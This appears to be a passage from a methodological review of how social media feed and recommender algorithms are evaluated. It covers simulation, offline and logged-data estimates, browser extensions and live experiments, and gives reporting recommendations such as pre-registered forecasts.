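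Ye and colleagues simulated an echo chamber on social media. Changing how strongly similar users were linked, or which users were the hubs, consistently changed the amount of polarization. They argue that a simulation needs modest checks if it is meant only to suggest ideas, more if it is meant to explain a mechanism, and the most if it is meant to guide policy. A simulation used to argue that a platform should change its feed belongs in the last group.

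### When the "online" test is also simulated

In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) compared 11 recommenders in six environments. Offline scores, which are calculated on held-back ratings, were correlated with online performance in all six. Beyond a certain point, however, better offline scores brought little improvement in online performance.

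But "online" here means a simulation, in which Krauth and colleagues measured performance by the ratings that simulated users gave to recommended items. The study therefore shows that offline and online tests agree when neither involves real people. It can't confirm that the offline results Zhang and colleagues labelled "Real-World" predict what people would do. The offline test was also easier than it would be on a platform, because its ratings were drawn at random, while real logs mostly cover items that an earlier recommender showed.

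In one exception, the simulated users grew fonder of topics they saw often. A recommender that showed everyone the highest-rated items did much better than random suggestions, although the two had almost the same offline score. It succeeded by pushing users' tastes towards what it showed, and when the researchers held tastes fixed, it did no better than random. A simulation with fixed preferences would therefore miss this effect, as the offline test did.

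Krauth and colleagues conclude that success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success on a platform, but that failure is strong evidence against a recommender. Their claim about failure is reasonable when a recommender can't learn even simple, consistent tastes, but less convincing when a feed's benefits depend on something the model leaves out. For example, a feed designed to prevent boredom will look useless if simulated users never get bored.

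### What the alternatives can answer

A company can sometimes evaluate a new policy from its existing logs. Suppose a platform currently puts a news post at the top of the feed in a random 10% of visits and a joke in the rest. In 1,000 visits, news gets 20 clicks from 100 showings, and jokes get 270 from 900. To estimate what would happen if news appeared half the time, an analyst weights each click by

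chance of showing that post under the new policy / chance under the old policy

The weight is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for news and 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 for jokes. The estimated click rate is (20 × 5 + 270 × 0.56) / 1,000 ≈ 25%, compared with 29% now.

Unlike simulation, the method needs no rule for how users behave, which is a big advantage. But if the old policy never showed news, there would be no clicks on news to weight. This problem is much worse for whole feeds, because ten posts can appear in 3.6 million orders and few logged feeds will match the new policy's. Bernardi and colleagues say the method has reasonable statistical power only when the new policy is close to the old one, so it is rarely suited to evaluating a switch from a ranked feed to a newest-first one.

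The other methods trade off access, realism and scope differently.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | What follows from stated assumptions when every user's feed changes | Whether the assumptions are right | None, though data help |
| Logged data | The direct effect of a policy close to the current one | Effects of very different feeds, or of users on one another | Logs and the probability of each post being shown |
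| Audit with automated accounts | What the platform shows an account with a given history | How people would react | An ordinary account |
| Browser extension | How real people react to a changed feed | What happens when everyone has that feed | Willing participants |
| Live experiment | How a policy affects the people who get it | The full effect of a switch, if users affect one another | The platform's cooperation, or a choice of feeds it already offers |

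Browser extensions, like the one Piccardi and colleagues used on X, are the most useful addition for academics because they can test feeds the platform doesn't offer. But an extension mostly rearranges posts the platform has already sent, and participants' friends keep their usual feeds.

These methods work best together. An extension experiment can measure how people respond to posts in different places, and a simulation can then use those responses to estimate what would happen if everyone switched. Bernardi and colleagues propose a similar sequence for companies, which would first study the system in simulation, then compare the best candidates using logged data, and finally run a live experiment.

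### Can outsiders learn from a model they can't check?

Gausen, Guo and Luk argue in *An Approach to Sociotechnical Transparency of Social Media Algorithms Using Agent-Based Modelling* that simulation can help regulators and the public understand a platform that won't give them access. Companies choose what to disclose, and published code doesn't show how an algorithm and its users affect each other. Audits with automated accounts tend to be small and show only the current system. A model calibrated to public data can include millions of interactions and test alternatives to it.

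They tried this on X with three sets of 50 tweets from February 2023, about an earthquake in Turkey, the Brit Awards, and a balloon incident. Their feed ranked posts by a mixture of recency, popularity, similarity of belief, and chance. They first calibrated how likely simulated users were to retweet each story, then searched for the mixture that best reproduced the real retweets over time. For the earthquake, the best mixture gave 50% of the weight to similarity of belief and 43% to popularity. For the Brit Awards, it gave about half to chance. Recency had little weight for any story.

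Gausen and colleagues conclude that the model captures real behaviour on X, but they measured its fit on the same retweets they had used to calibrate it. The error in total retweets was almost zero because calibration had already fixed the totals.

The weights also depend on the assumed behaviour rule. If like-minded people retweet one another by choice, the weights could wrongly suggest that X's algorithm favours like-minded accounts. The large weight on chance may mean that X's ranking relied on signals missing from the model. A useful first test would be to generate artificial retweets with known weights and check whether the method recovers those weights. A direct test would compare the simulated feeds with real ones, but Gausen and colleagues point out that individual feeds aren't public. They also say their method isn't mature enough for auditing or regulation.

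This limits what outsiders can conclude, but their models are still useful. Participants can donate their feeds, as they did in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, and researchers can request platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Models can also help a regulator decide what to ask for. In the example with friends and pages, the regulator needs a few users' reactions to a shuffled feed, not the source code or a billion more rows of ordinary logs.

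### What a study should report

A study that draws conclusions about a real platform should state its behaviour rule in full and say whether each number came from logs, an experiment or a guess. It should also show how the result changes under other rules that fit the same data. Adjusting the numbers within one rule isn't enough. In the example, changing the chance of a like on a friend's post from 30% to 25% or 35% would never reveal that position might matter instead.

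Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, suggests plotting the outcome against each uncertain assumption. If the same feed algorithm performs best across the whole plausible range, the assumption's exact value matters little. If the best algorithm changes, the plot shows which quantity researchers most need to measure. When language models simulate the users, the comparison should also be repeated with reworded prompts and at least one other model.

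Each comparison also needs a simple baseline and repeated runs, with the spread reported alongside the average. For a study of reactions, the baseline could be simulated users who pick posts at random. Such users would almost have passed the test that Li, Wertz and colleagues set for their simulated news readers. For a forecast of a live test, the baseline could be a prediction of no change. If a complex model can't beat the baseline, the comparison gives no evidence that the complexity helps.

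Finally, researchers should publish a forecast before anyone knows the live result. The forecast should name the outcome, the direction of the change and a range for its size. "Engagement will be affected" is too vague to be proved wrong, so a forecast should be more like "likes will fall by 5% to 15% in the first month." Researchers should also register every forecast they make, because a team that publishes only its successes can look accurate by chance.
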